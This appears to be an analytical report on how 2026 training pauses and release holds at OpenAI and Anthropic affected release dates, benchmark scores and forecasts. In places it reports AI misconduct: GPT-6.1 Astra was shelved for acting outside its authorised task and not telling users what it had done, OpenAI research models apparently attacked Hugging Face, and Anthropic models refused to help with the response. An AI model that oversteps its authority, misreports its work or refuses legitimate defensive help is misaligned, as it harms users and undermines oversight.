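In the data that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September, before Astra's release, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 162.5 points. OpenAI's highest score was 161.7, for GPT-5.5 Pro. The difference of 0.8 points equals about 20 days of progress and is too small to show which model was better. If OpenAI had a model that scored 165 points and released it six weeks late, customers who use only OpenAI's models would be 3.3 points worse off during the delay, and those who can switch to Anthropic would be 2.5 points worse off. If Anthropic released a model that scored 164 points three weeks into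 the delay, the loss for customers who can switch would fall to one point for the remaining three weeks.

Competition limits the delay much less when both leaders are late. The next developer in the data was Moonshot, a Chinese company whose Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July. OpenAI had passed that score in early March, so Moonshot was a little over four months behind. At 14 points a year, it would need about another four months to reach Fable 5's score. A joint delay of two or six weeks would therefore hold back the whole market, and other developers would begin to limit the loss only after several months. It could take longer, because Amodei, in the passage StanislavKrym reproduced, puts the American lead over Chinese models as high as six to 12 months.

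Joint delays are also more likely than they would be if pauses happened at random, because developers with similar models and test environments will tend to run into the same problems at the same time. Last summer's pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, overlapped and had similar causes.

### When a late model slows its successor

The calculation so far has assumed a fixed rate of progress. But developers use their best models to help build the next ones. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes the resulting loop, called recursive self-improvement (RSI). A more capable model does more of the research, so its successor arrives sooner and does even more. A training pause slows this loop, but a release hold does not, as long as staff can still use the model.

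If a new model would multiply research speed by k, and staff get it d days late, its successor is late by d × (1 − 1/k) days. This delay is always less than d, so feedback alone cannot turn a six-week delay into a six-month one. The same calculation applied to Anthropic's 14-day rule.

The best evidence on k is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR had access to internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI"), METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After allowing for other uncertainties, METR estimated a speed-up of about 2, possibly anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use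 of AI and was confident that faster growth in computing was not the cause.

Other estimates are lower. thezvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 gave at least 1.5, and the one for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku 5.5 figure because it includes unreleased models. In an OpenAI survey, the company's researchers said they would give up a median of 40% of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents for three months. If the remaining 60% could then do as much as the full team without agents, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That is a gain in labour productivity, and overall progress also depends on computing.

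These numbers describe the effect of a year's progress or of having AI at all, so none of them is k. If four successive models contributed equally to METR's 1.9, each made research about 1.17 times as fast, and a six-week delay to one of them would make its successor about six days late. If a single model accounted for the entire gain, its successor would be 20 days late. Faster progress also widens the capability gap caused by any lag that persists. Being six weeks behind means being 1.6 ECI points behind when progress is 14 points a year, and 3.2 points behind when it is 28.

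METR raises several objections to its own estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later years look fast. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders cannot check the 80%. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much". In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff answered with little thought and one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

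OpenAI's data also suggest limits. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that a rise in research activity does not by itself establish faster scientific progress. However, METR noted that its estimate could be too low if AI takes over more of the research. It foresaw no major bottleneck in the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. For a pause of a few weeks, the feedback effect probably amounts to days. It would matter much more for a pause of several months at a company whose models did most of the research.

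### Predictions for the release record

A single two-week pause should be almost impossible to see in release dates, because the gaps between OpenAI's main releases already vary by more than that. From GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, these releases were 28 to 77 days apart.

Scores should be nearly as uninformative. Epoch AI's trend predicts that a new leading model would score 165.3 points on 3 September, the day of Astra's release, with a 90% prediction interval from 162.0 to 170.8. An otherwise typical model would score 164.8 with two weeks' less progress, 163.7 with six weeks' less, and 161.8 with three months' less. Only the three-month shortfall would put the score outside the interval, by 0.2 points.

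The second release after a pause should be better evidence than the first of whether the delay persists. If it does, the second release will follow the first after the usual gap. If the developer has caught up, the gap will be shorter by about the length of the delay. Permanent monitoring would lengthen every gap a little, unless the developer bought more computing power.

The hold on OpenAI's largest RL run should affect only later versions of Astra, and Anthropic's postponement of pretraining should affect only its next generation of models. If Anthropic merely used a natural break in its schedule, as one commenter suspected, that generation will arrive on time, and the models before it may come slightly faster than usual.

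The best score available on the market should keep rising if only one of the two leading developers is late, and stall if both are. If it stalls when only one is known to have paused, then either the other was further behind than its scores suggested or it had also paused without telling anyone.

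## Releases and benchmark results before and after the pauses

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 56 days after GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the release was "delayed a certain number of weeks because everything was paused after Hugging Face". OpenAI then spent more time making the launch safe. The delay cannot be detected from the release dates alone, because the four previous gaps between OpenAI's main releases were 56, 28, 49 and 77 days. This is consistent with the schedule calculations, which predicted that a short delay would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation in release dates.

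### Releases and scores since June

The table lists the main releases from June to early December, with their scores on the Intelligence Index, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, and on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the November version of the Intelligence Index combines nine tests, which cover knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Artificial Analysis changed the Intelligence Index several times during the period, so only scores from the same month's version are comparable.

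| Release date | Developer and model | Artificial Analysis index (version) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5 | 50 (September) | 162.5 |
| 9 July | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol | 47 (September) | 161.1 |
| July | Moonshot: Kimi K3 | – | 157.3 |
| By 17 August | DeepSeek: V4 Pro 0813 | 53 (August) | – |
| By 17 August | Alibaba: Qwen 3.8 27B | 52 (August) | – |
| Between June and early September | Anthropic: Claude Opus 5 | 51 (September) | – |
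| Early September | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.1 | 53 (September) | – |
| 3 September | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | 53 (September), 57 (November) | – |
| By mid-September | Z.ai: GLM-5.3 Flash | 42 (September) | – |
| 22 September | Anthropic: Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – |
| 29 September | OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Sol | – | – |
| 1 October | Google: Gemini 4 Argon | – | – |
| October or early November | Google: Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 (November) | – |
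| 9 November | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 65 for Fable (November) | – |
| 17 November | OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 (November) | – |
| 17 November | OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 (November) | – |
| About 18 November | Google: Gemini 4 Neon | 61 (November) | – |

Changing the tests in an index can affect scores as much as changing the model. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* ("The leadership race in AI") follows the Artificial Analysis index through the week after Astra's launch. Fable 5.1 began that week ahead of Astra, 66 points to 61. Four days later, Artificial Analysis removed a science test that had become too easy and added harder tests, and the lead shrank to 57 against 55. Three days after that, it added tests of command-line work and business automation, and the models tied at 53. Neither model had changed, so the revisions had erased a five-point lead, almost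 as much as the six points between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Fable 5.2's score also depends on how much computing it uses on each task. It scores 65 at the highest setting and 62 at the next one down, which matches GPT-6.2 Astra's score, according to thezvi in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

### GPT-6 Astra after the summer pause

Astra's general knowledge ends on 30 April, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. OpenAI had therefore probably finished most of Astra's pretraining before the Hugging Face incident in July, and the two-week pause interrupted its RL.

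The spokesperson gave two reasons for Astra's delay, the RL pause and the extra safety work, but did not say how much each contributed. The pause can account for about two weeks at most, unless the new security rules also slowed training after it resumed. Forlini describes Astra as a few weeks late. If that means four weeks, at least half the delay came from something other than the pause.

The gap between the releases of GPT-5.6 and Astra understates any delay the pause caused, because GPT-5.6 was itself held back before the pause. In late June the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6 and approve customers one at a time (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, 26 June). If OpenAI would otherwise have launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the gap would have been 69 days instead of 56.

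Astra's scores show no clear loss either. The RL experiments on smaller models suggested that missing training would hurt performance most on long tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) found one such result, on a test of work from 44 occupations, where Astra scored about 45 Elo points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have been stopping too soon.

Astra improved on other long tasks, however. It gained about 90 Elo points on simulated projects that would take people several weeks and involve thousands of files. Its score rose from 40% to 59% for command-line work and from 60% to 69% for automating business software. OpenAI may also have trained Astra to use fewer turns, since the model used only a third as many tokens as its predecessor on coding tasks. If the pause weakened Astra, the effect was too small or too scattered to identify in these results.

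### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, during its second training pause, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and for telling users what it had done.

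Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its task and preventing laziness, or giving up when the work becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

More RL tends to make agents more persistent, and a persistent agent may get past an obstacle by doing something it was not allowed to do. The problem with GPT-6.1 Astra could therefore have come from RL making it too persistent, rather than from missing training. If so, finishing a run sooner would not have brought the release forward.

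The pause could still have lengthened the hold. OpenAI had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, so it probably could not retrain GPT-6.1 Astra or test a corrected version until 1 October. IT之家 reports that, according to OpenAI's November account, the stop lasted 11 days, which is the time from the incident on 20 September to the restart.

While training of its most capable models was paused, OpenAI withheld one trained model and released another. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September and launched GPT-6.1 Sol at its developer conference the next day, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*. Sol is cheaper than Astra and meant for everyday work.

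### GPT-6.2 Astra and the paused runs

Customers waited until 17 November for a better Astra model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that it arrived nearly two months after OpenAI scrapped its predecessor. The release came 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, close to the longest gap between OpenAI's main releases in the previous year.

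Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) ("OpenAI announces Astra and Sol, the first GPT-6.2 models") reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's index score was five points higher than GPT-6 Astra's, while the cost per task fell from $6.24 to $4.00. GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score of 57 at $1.01 per task. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also reports a gain of nine percentage points on a test of scientific work.

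OpenAI has not said which later version of Astra used the large RL run that it restarted on 28 August. GPT-6.1 Astra could have used at most about four weeks of it, because OpenAI shelved that model on 28 September and had already paused training again. GPT-6.2 Astra is a better candidate because it was released 81 days after the restart, or 70 excluding the September pause, which is enough time for several weeks of RL followed by testing. The run could also have been for a model that is still unreleased.

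If GPT-6.2 Astra did depend on that run, the August hold and the September pause could together have delayed it by several weeks. But OpenAI also had to fix whatever had gone wrong in GPT-6.1 Astra, and that work could have caused the same delay.

thezvi writes that most feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was negative, and that the model solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted and tends to do more than was asked. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had more to do to make its models pleasant to work with. An index of completed tasks measures these problems poorly, so the release may have helped users less than the five-point increase suggests.

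OpenAI expects slower releases to continue. The day after the launch, it wrote that its new requirements, such as safety cases and stronger evidence of alignment during training, "slow the pace of model releases". In a later post, OpenAI described the pause in training and evaluation as a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

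### Anthropic's releases and the Mythos hold

The effect of Anthropic's summer pause is even harder to see in its release dates. The company released Fable 5.1 in early September, Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. It has not said whether the pause interrupted the training of any of these models. Fable 5.1 scored three points higher than Fable 5 on the September index, and Fable 5.2 ranked first in November.

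The postponement of pretraining affects only later models. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports it as a delay to the next model, which will be true only if Anthropic cannot recover the time before release.

Tech Trenches argues that the delay did Anthropic little harm because the products earning money that quarter "arrived on schedule". But nobody outside the company saw the original dates for Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2, so outsiders can't tell whether those models were early, on time or late.

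Anthropic's longest known release delay came before any of the pauses. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The starting date is uncertain because Anthropic was still running RL on Mythos Preview in February, and the leaked announcement that described training as complete dates from 26 March. Amodei may be counting from when Anthropic had a version good enough to sell. Depending on the starting date, the public waited between 11 and 18 weeks for Fable 5, which came out on 9 June.

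Epoch AI's scores make the claim about the lead plausible. In early February, the best released model was GPT-5.3 Codex, with 156.2 points. A model as good as Fable 5 would have been 6.3 points ahead, a lead of more than five months at the recent rate of progress. The February version of Mythos was probably weaker than Fable 5, but even if it had scored two points lower, it would have led by more than three months. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro in March and GPT-5.5 Pro in April, and by June Fable 5's lead had fallen to 0.8 points, or about 20 days.

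### Time lost to holds and to pauses

The table compares how long users waited because of each decision. It counts restricted access as a partial hold and, in those cases, gives the wait for people without access. The ranges reflect uncertain dates.

| Decision | Type | Who waited | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, from February | Release hold | General public | 11 to 18 |
| Mythos, from February | Release hold | Organisations chosen for Mythos Preview | 1 to 9 |
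| GPT-5.6, late June | Staggered release | Customers awaiting approval | About 2, if OpenAI had planned to launch on 26 June |
| GPT-6 Astra, summer | Training pause, then safety work | All customers | "A few", of which the pause explains about 2 at most |
| Astra's advanced cyber abilities | Restricted access | Customers without approval | At least 10 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Release hold | Astra customers | 2.5 to 7 |
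| OpenAI's September pause | Training pause | Users of any model that depended on the paused runs | About 1.5 at most, unless OpenAI had to repeat work |
| Anthropic's summer pause | Training pause | Unknown | Unknown |

In 2026, release holds seem to have delayed users' access to models more than training pauses did. One reason is that slack in the schedule can absorb part of a pause but none of a hold on a finished model. Developers have also ended their known RL pauses within weeks, while the Mythos hold lasted months.

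Restrictions on who may use a model can last even longer, and indefinitely for customers who are never approved. Forlini reports that OpenAI first gave Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, including the US government. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that in November, about ten weeks after Astra's launch, OpenAI was still limiting a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved security customers. That model had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing.

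OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks might also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task running through OpenAI's API stops.

Price also restricts access. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* reports that OpenAI included Astra in its $20 monthly plan, while Anthropic included Fable 5.1 only in plans costing $100 or more. The two models had the same index score in September, but for many people paying $20 a month, Astra was the first model of that quality they could use without extra charges. A delay to Astra therefore affected them more than it affected a company that could afford either model. People on OpenAI's free plan had no date for access, according to Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* ("The newest artificial intelligence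 works wonders. It is on the market from today").

AI companies may never release some of their models. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) ("New AIs are already too powerful to be released") summarises an Axios investigation based on more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Employees said that unreleased models were better than anything on the market at mathematics, science and AI research, but harder to control, and that some might never reach the public. Neither company has announced a policy of withholding models permanently. Outsiders can still benefit from a withheld model's work. For example, anyone can use the mathematician Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he produced with the help of a research version of Claude.

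### Whether rivals filled the gap

When OpenAI delayed Astra in the summer, customers who were free to switch had good alternatives. Anthropic had been selling Fable 5 since June, and by early September it had added Opus 5, which scored 51 on the September index, two points below Astra. Until Astra was released, customers who used only OpenAI's models had GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored six points below Astra.

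Meta also continued its work, as PYMNTS reported in August in *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 around the start of September, and the model scored 48, one point more than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The Chinese developers' models still trailed the leading ones. TRT Haber singles out GLM-5.3 Flash among open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It scored 42 on the September index, 11 points below Astra and five below the OpenAI model already on sale. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones.

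Chinese models did better against OpenAI's cheaper models. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in August that Qwen 3.8 27B, a small model from Alibaba, had the same index score as GPT-5.6 Luna, and that DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 was one point ahead of both. A Chinese model also proved useful to a customer blocked by safety restrictions. Forlini reports that Anthropic's models refused to help Hugging Face deal with the attack by OpenAI's models, so the company turned to an open Chinese model.

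In the autumn, during the hold, Gemini 4 Carbon overtook GPT-6 Astra, scoring 60 on the November index to GPT-6 Astra's 57. Fable 5.2 then reached 65 on 9 November, eight days before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 62. By the second week of November, customers who could switch had lost little or nothing from the absence of GPT-6.1 Astra, unless it would have been much better than GPT-6.2 Astra, its eventual replacement.

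Gemini 4 Neon came out about a day after GPT-6.2 Astra, too late to help during the hold. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* gives its score as 61, third overall. Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* reports that Artificial Analysis considered this a small gain over Carbon, at about 17% lower cost per task. Neon's main effect was on price. Google charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, well under half of what OpenAI charges for GPT-6.2 Astra.

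Google launched the first of these models, Argon, three days after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Their training must have begun much earlier, so Google can hardly have built them in response to OpenAI's troubles. Rivals filled the gap because they happened to have models ready. In the summer Google had nothing comparable, and its best model in early September ranked only tenth on the index, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026).

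The schedule calculations predicted that the best score on the market would stall if both leading developers were late. On the September index, it rose slowly over the summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some training, from 50 in June to 53 in early September. On the November index, it rose from at least 57 in September to 65 in November. These figures suggest a stall followed by a recovery, although points on the two versions of the index are not equivalent. The autumn rise would be smaller if Fable 5.1 scored higher than Astra on the November version, as it did on the first version Artificial Analysis used that September.

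### Why the record cannot isolate a pause

Measuring how a pause affected a release date requires knowing when the model would have come out without the pause, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published its original schedule. Other developers' release dates are a poor substitute because ordinary delays can be longer than the pauses. Google had announced no training pause, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said that Gemini 3.5 Pro would arrive in June, but Fortune found it still unreleased on 3 September, at least nine weeks late. In November, Google presented Neon as a replacement for the older Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that 3.5 Pro never went on sale. If an analyst had used Google as the comparison without a pause, OpenAI's pause would have appeared to speed up OpenAI's releases.

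Developers are generally more likely to pause when their models have become powerful enough to cause alarm. OpenAI, for example, slowed down partly because Astra was unusually capable. Models from paused runs may therefore score higher than average even if the pause weakened them, so comparing them with other models could lead to the false conclusion that interrupting training improves models.

Almost every OpenAI flagship since June has been restricted or delayed for reasons unrelated to the amount of RL it received. Such holds hide progress inside the companies. thezvi notes that METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic is much clearer when unreleased models are included, and that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump at Mythos with no general acceleration. The release record can therefore miss both slowdowns and speed-ups in the underlying research.

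Pretraining is another source of progress that could conceal the effect of a pause. In November OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. METR calculated from these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, data and compute, would suggest a slowdown.

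thezvi describes the change model by model. There was little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from RL and other later training. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 in February 2026. It was much lower by GPT-6.2, and the next internal model is further ahead. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automated research, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

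Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement, according to thezvi, who also reports that OpenAI admits it had little text to test on. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. That change came too early to explain the fall in 2026, but if the newer tokens are longer and so harder to predict, it would hide some of the earlier progress and make METR's ratio too high.

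Even a much smaller acceleration could hide the effect of a pause. In Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, GPT-4.5 had a pretraining loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored ten points higher on Anthropic's capability index. The last quarter of o3's RL added at most about 0.8 points on the same index. If both relationships held for newer models, lowering pretraining loss by just over 0.002 would make up for missing the last quarter of an RL run. OpenAI's figures show that its pretraining loss has fallen by about 0.15 since GPT-4, mostly in 2026. At the 2026 pace, a fall of 0.002 takes less than a week. This estimate is rough and based on a handful of models, but pretraining gains would have to be many times smaller for the effect of a short pause to be noticeable.

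The release dates could reveal only a very large effect. OpenAI's four gaps between releases before the summer pause averaged 52.5 days, and the two since then, which ended with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 65.5. The 13-day increase is consistent with OpenAI's new requirements slowing its releases, but it could easily be chance. With six gaps that vary this much, the averages would have to differ by about 45 days for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

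Benchmark scores are also too imprecise to reliably show the effect of a short pause. On Epoch AI's index, the 90% confidence interval for a leading model extends about three points either way. If the errors for two models are independent, their scores have to differ by about 4.4 points, or nearly four months of progress, before the difference is clear. On the Artificial Analysis index, GPT-6.2 Astra gained five points in 75 days, or one point every 15 days. At that rate, a two-week pause would lower a model's score by about one point, while changing Fable 5.2's effort setting moves its score by three.

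A complete stop in a developer's progress should show up in these data if it lasted four months or more, but two-week pauses and even a six-week postponement should be too short to appear. Of the 2026 delays whose length outsiders can estimate, only the Mythos hold came close to four months, and it was a hold on the model's release.

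## Predicting pauses and release dates from public signals

Release dates and benchmark scores reveal little about a short pause, even in hindsight, and predicting a pause is harder. Prediction involves three separate forecasts: whether a developer will pause training, how long the pause will last, and when the next model will come out. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that its largest RL run was on hold. The hold lasted another ten days, Astra went on sale 16 days after the announcement, and OpenAI paused training again in September. Forecasting one of these correctly would have helped little with the others, because the paused run was for later versions of Astra.

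The simplest way to forecast a pause is to count earlier ones. OpenAI paused frontier training at least twice in 2026. If pauses occur randomly at a constant rate of *r* per month, the chance of at least one in the next *t* months is 1 − e^(−*rt*). Two pauses in the five months since July imply a 70% chance of another within three months, while two in the 11 months since January imply a 42% chance. Starting the count at the first pause overstates the rate, but starting in January includes months when OpenAI's models were less capable and it monitored fewer training jobs.

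The length of a pause is hard to forecast because developers usually announce conditions for restarting rather than dates. One of OpenAI's two RL pauses lasted two weeks and the other about six days, while the hold on its largest run lasted at least four weeks if it began in July. An outsider with no other information might guess that a pause will last between one and six weeks. To forecast the release date, the outsider also needs to know which model the pause affects, how much slack that model's schedule has, and whether safety tests will lead the developer to hold the release.

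### How late the public learns

The disclosure lag is the time between a pause or restart and the day the public learns of it.

| Event | Date of event | Date of disclosure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI begins its two-week RL pause | Probably July, and no later than 4 August | 18 August | At least 14 days |
| OpenAI ends that pause | By 14 August, if it began in July | 18 August | At least 4 days, if it began in July |
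| OpenAI puts its largest RL run on hold | Uncertain | 18 August | At least 18 days, if the hold began in July |
| OpenAI restarts that run | 28 August | 1 September | 4 days |
| OpenAI stops one research model's run | About 20 September | 25 September | About 5 days |
| OpenAI pauses other frontier training | 20 to 25 September | 25 September | 0 to 5 days |
| OpenAI resumes training | 1 October | 23 October | 22 days |
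| Anthropic begins its summer pause | Late July or August | 1 September | Up to about 5 weeks |
| Anthropic ends its summer pause | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining | Decided by 26 October | 26 October | Unknown, but disclosed before the planned November start |

Attentive outsiders knew about OpenAI's pause slightly earlier than the table suggests, because Sam Altman had mentioned a pause in training by 30 July. OpenAI gave the pause's length and scope on 18 August, four weeks after it published its first notice of the Hugging Face incident on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

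Pauses look longer than they are when restarts are disclosed late. After OpenAI announced the hold on its largest run, outsiders didn't learn that it was over for 14 days, although it had ended after 10. After the September announcement, they didn't learn that training had resumed for 28 days, although it had resumed after 6. In mid-October, anyone relying on the company's statements would have thought its frontier training had been stopped for about three weeks, when it had been running again for two weeks.

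OpenAI may have delayed longer because it was waiting for a fix to a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. This would explain why it announced the flaw and the restart on the same day. Its AI agents found the flaw while testing the company's defences during the pause. Reuters, in a story carried by BNN Bloomberg, reports that Brotli's developers released updated versions after OpenAI told them about the flaw.

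A training run can stay secret for longer than a pause lasts. In May and June, OpenAI began RL on several research models that it did not intend to release, one of which later drove the activity behind the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI described these runs publicly on 26 August, eight to 17 weeks after they started. If it had paused one of them in June, outsiders would not have known that the run existed.

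For this reason, silence is only weak evidence that training is continuing. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a developer has paused a run, and a 50% chance that it would have disclosed such a pause by now. Silence then lowers the chance of a pause only to 11%.

### What the public signals have been worth

A remark by a member of OpenAI's technical staff gave an early and accurate warning of the company's slowdown. At the Black Hat security conference in the first week of August, Michael Dalton said OpenAI had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios. He spoke a few days before OpenAI announced restrictions on Astra and about two weeks before it gave details of the RL pause. From the remark alone, outsiders could not tell which models the slowdown affected or how long it would last.

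Company posts contain more detail, but their record as predictors is mixed. In a post about mathematics on 1 August, OpenAI called Astra its "next major model", according to Polymarket's *OpenAI's Astra released by…?* (2026), a page where traders bet on the release date. Astra came out 33 days later. OpenAI also planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but it shelved the model. Anthropic said on 14 August that it did not need to pause its most capable models, but it paused some of its training at around that time.

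Anthropic's share-offering filing disclosed the pretraining delay on 26 October, 35 days before Amodei's essay, assuming both describe the same decision. But it disclosed the summer pause in higher-risk RL environments eight weeks after the press had reported it. News coverage of a filing can also blur the difference between pausing training and delaying its start. NDTV carried a syndicated story that began by saying Anthropic had "paused training" of its next flagship model, though pretraining of that model had not begun.

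Press leaks have been a better guide to a model's existence than to its release date. The March leak about Mythos was correct, but the general public waited another 75 days for Fable 5. A leak about GPT-5.5 was apparently more precise. Value the Markets' *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks* reports that traders put the chance of a release that same day at 93%, even though the leak's source was not especially credible. *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI released the model on 23 April. The leak was right if it concerned that day, as seems likely.

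Technical documents often come out too late to help with a forecast. OpenAI published Astra's system card with the model, so nobody could have used the card to predict the launch. The training summary required by EU law showed that some of Astra's training had taken place less than a month before release, but this was useful only in hindsight. Anthropic's August risk report described Model 2 before any release of the model, but Anthropic had still not released it by early November, so the report was not a sign that Model 2 would soon go on sale.

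People who follow AI releases also look for anonymous models on public test sites and for unreleased model names in software. There seems to be no well-documented case of either signal correctly or incorrectly predicting one of the main OpenAI and Anthropic releases of 2026. Polymarket's rules exclude "labeling errors, placeholder text, or version names" on OpenAI's website for models the public cannot use, so it evidently expects names to cause false alarms.

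Data-centre construction can indicate when a developer will be able to train a much larger model. OpenAI said it built Astra with its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs at a Stargate data-centre site, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). But construction is of little use for predicting or detecting a short pause, because a completed building does not show whether its chips are being used for an RL run or to serve customers while the run is paused.

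### The record of prediction markets

Prediction markets combine many of these signals into one number. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents implies a probability of about 40%. Polymarket and Kalshi are two of the largest such markets. Manifold uses play money, while Metaculus collects forecasts without betting.

On 14 August, Polymarket traders gave Astra a 40% chance of release by 15 September and a 78% chance by the end of that month. A few days later the figures were 59% and 72%, according to yam News' *OpenAI新AI模型數週內問世？* (2026) ("OpenAI's new AI model out within weeks?"). If OpenAI's announcement of a training pause on 18 August caused the change, it made traders expect an earlier release. That would have been sensible, because OpenAI had revealed that the two-week pause was already over.

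But the later prices may not be a reaction to that announcement. yam News published its article on the morning of 19 August in Taiwan, when it was still the evening of 18 August in the United States. It took the prices from an earlier Yahoo Finance report and mentioned only the slowdown that OpenAI had announced on 7 August. The article also reports that the market's estimate of the chance that GPT-6 would be released by 30 September had been as high as 78% in July. That estimate predates the 7 August announcement, but it was for a product with a different name, so it is not a clean comparison either.

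Prices after the restart are easier to date. *GPT-6 Release Date Odds* (Hari, 2026) reports that Kalshi traders put the chance of Astra's release before October at 98% to 99% on 2 September, the day after OpenAI disclosed that its largest run had resumed. News of the restart may not have caused this confidence, since the run was for later versions and Astra's launch was one day away.

The Brier score measures how accurate such probabilities were. It is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for one that was certain and wrong. The 40% chance of Astra by 15 September scores (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

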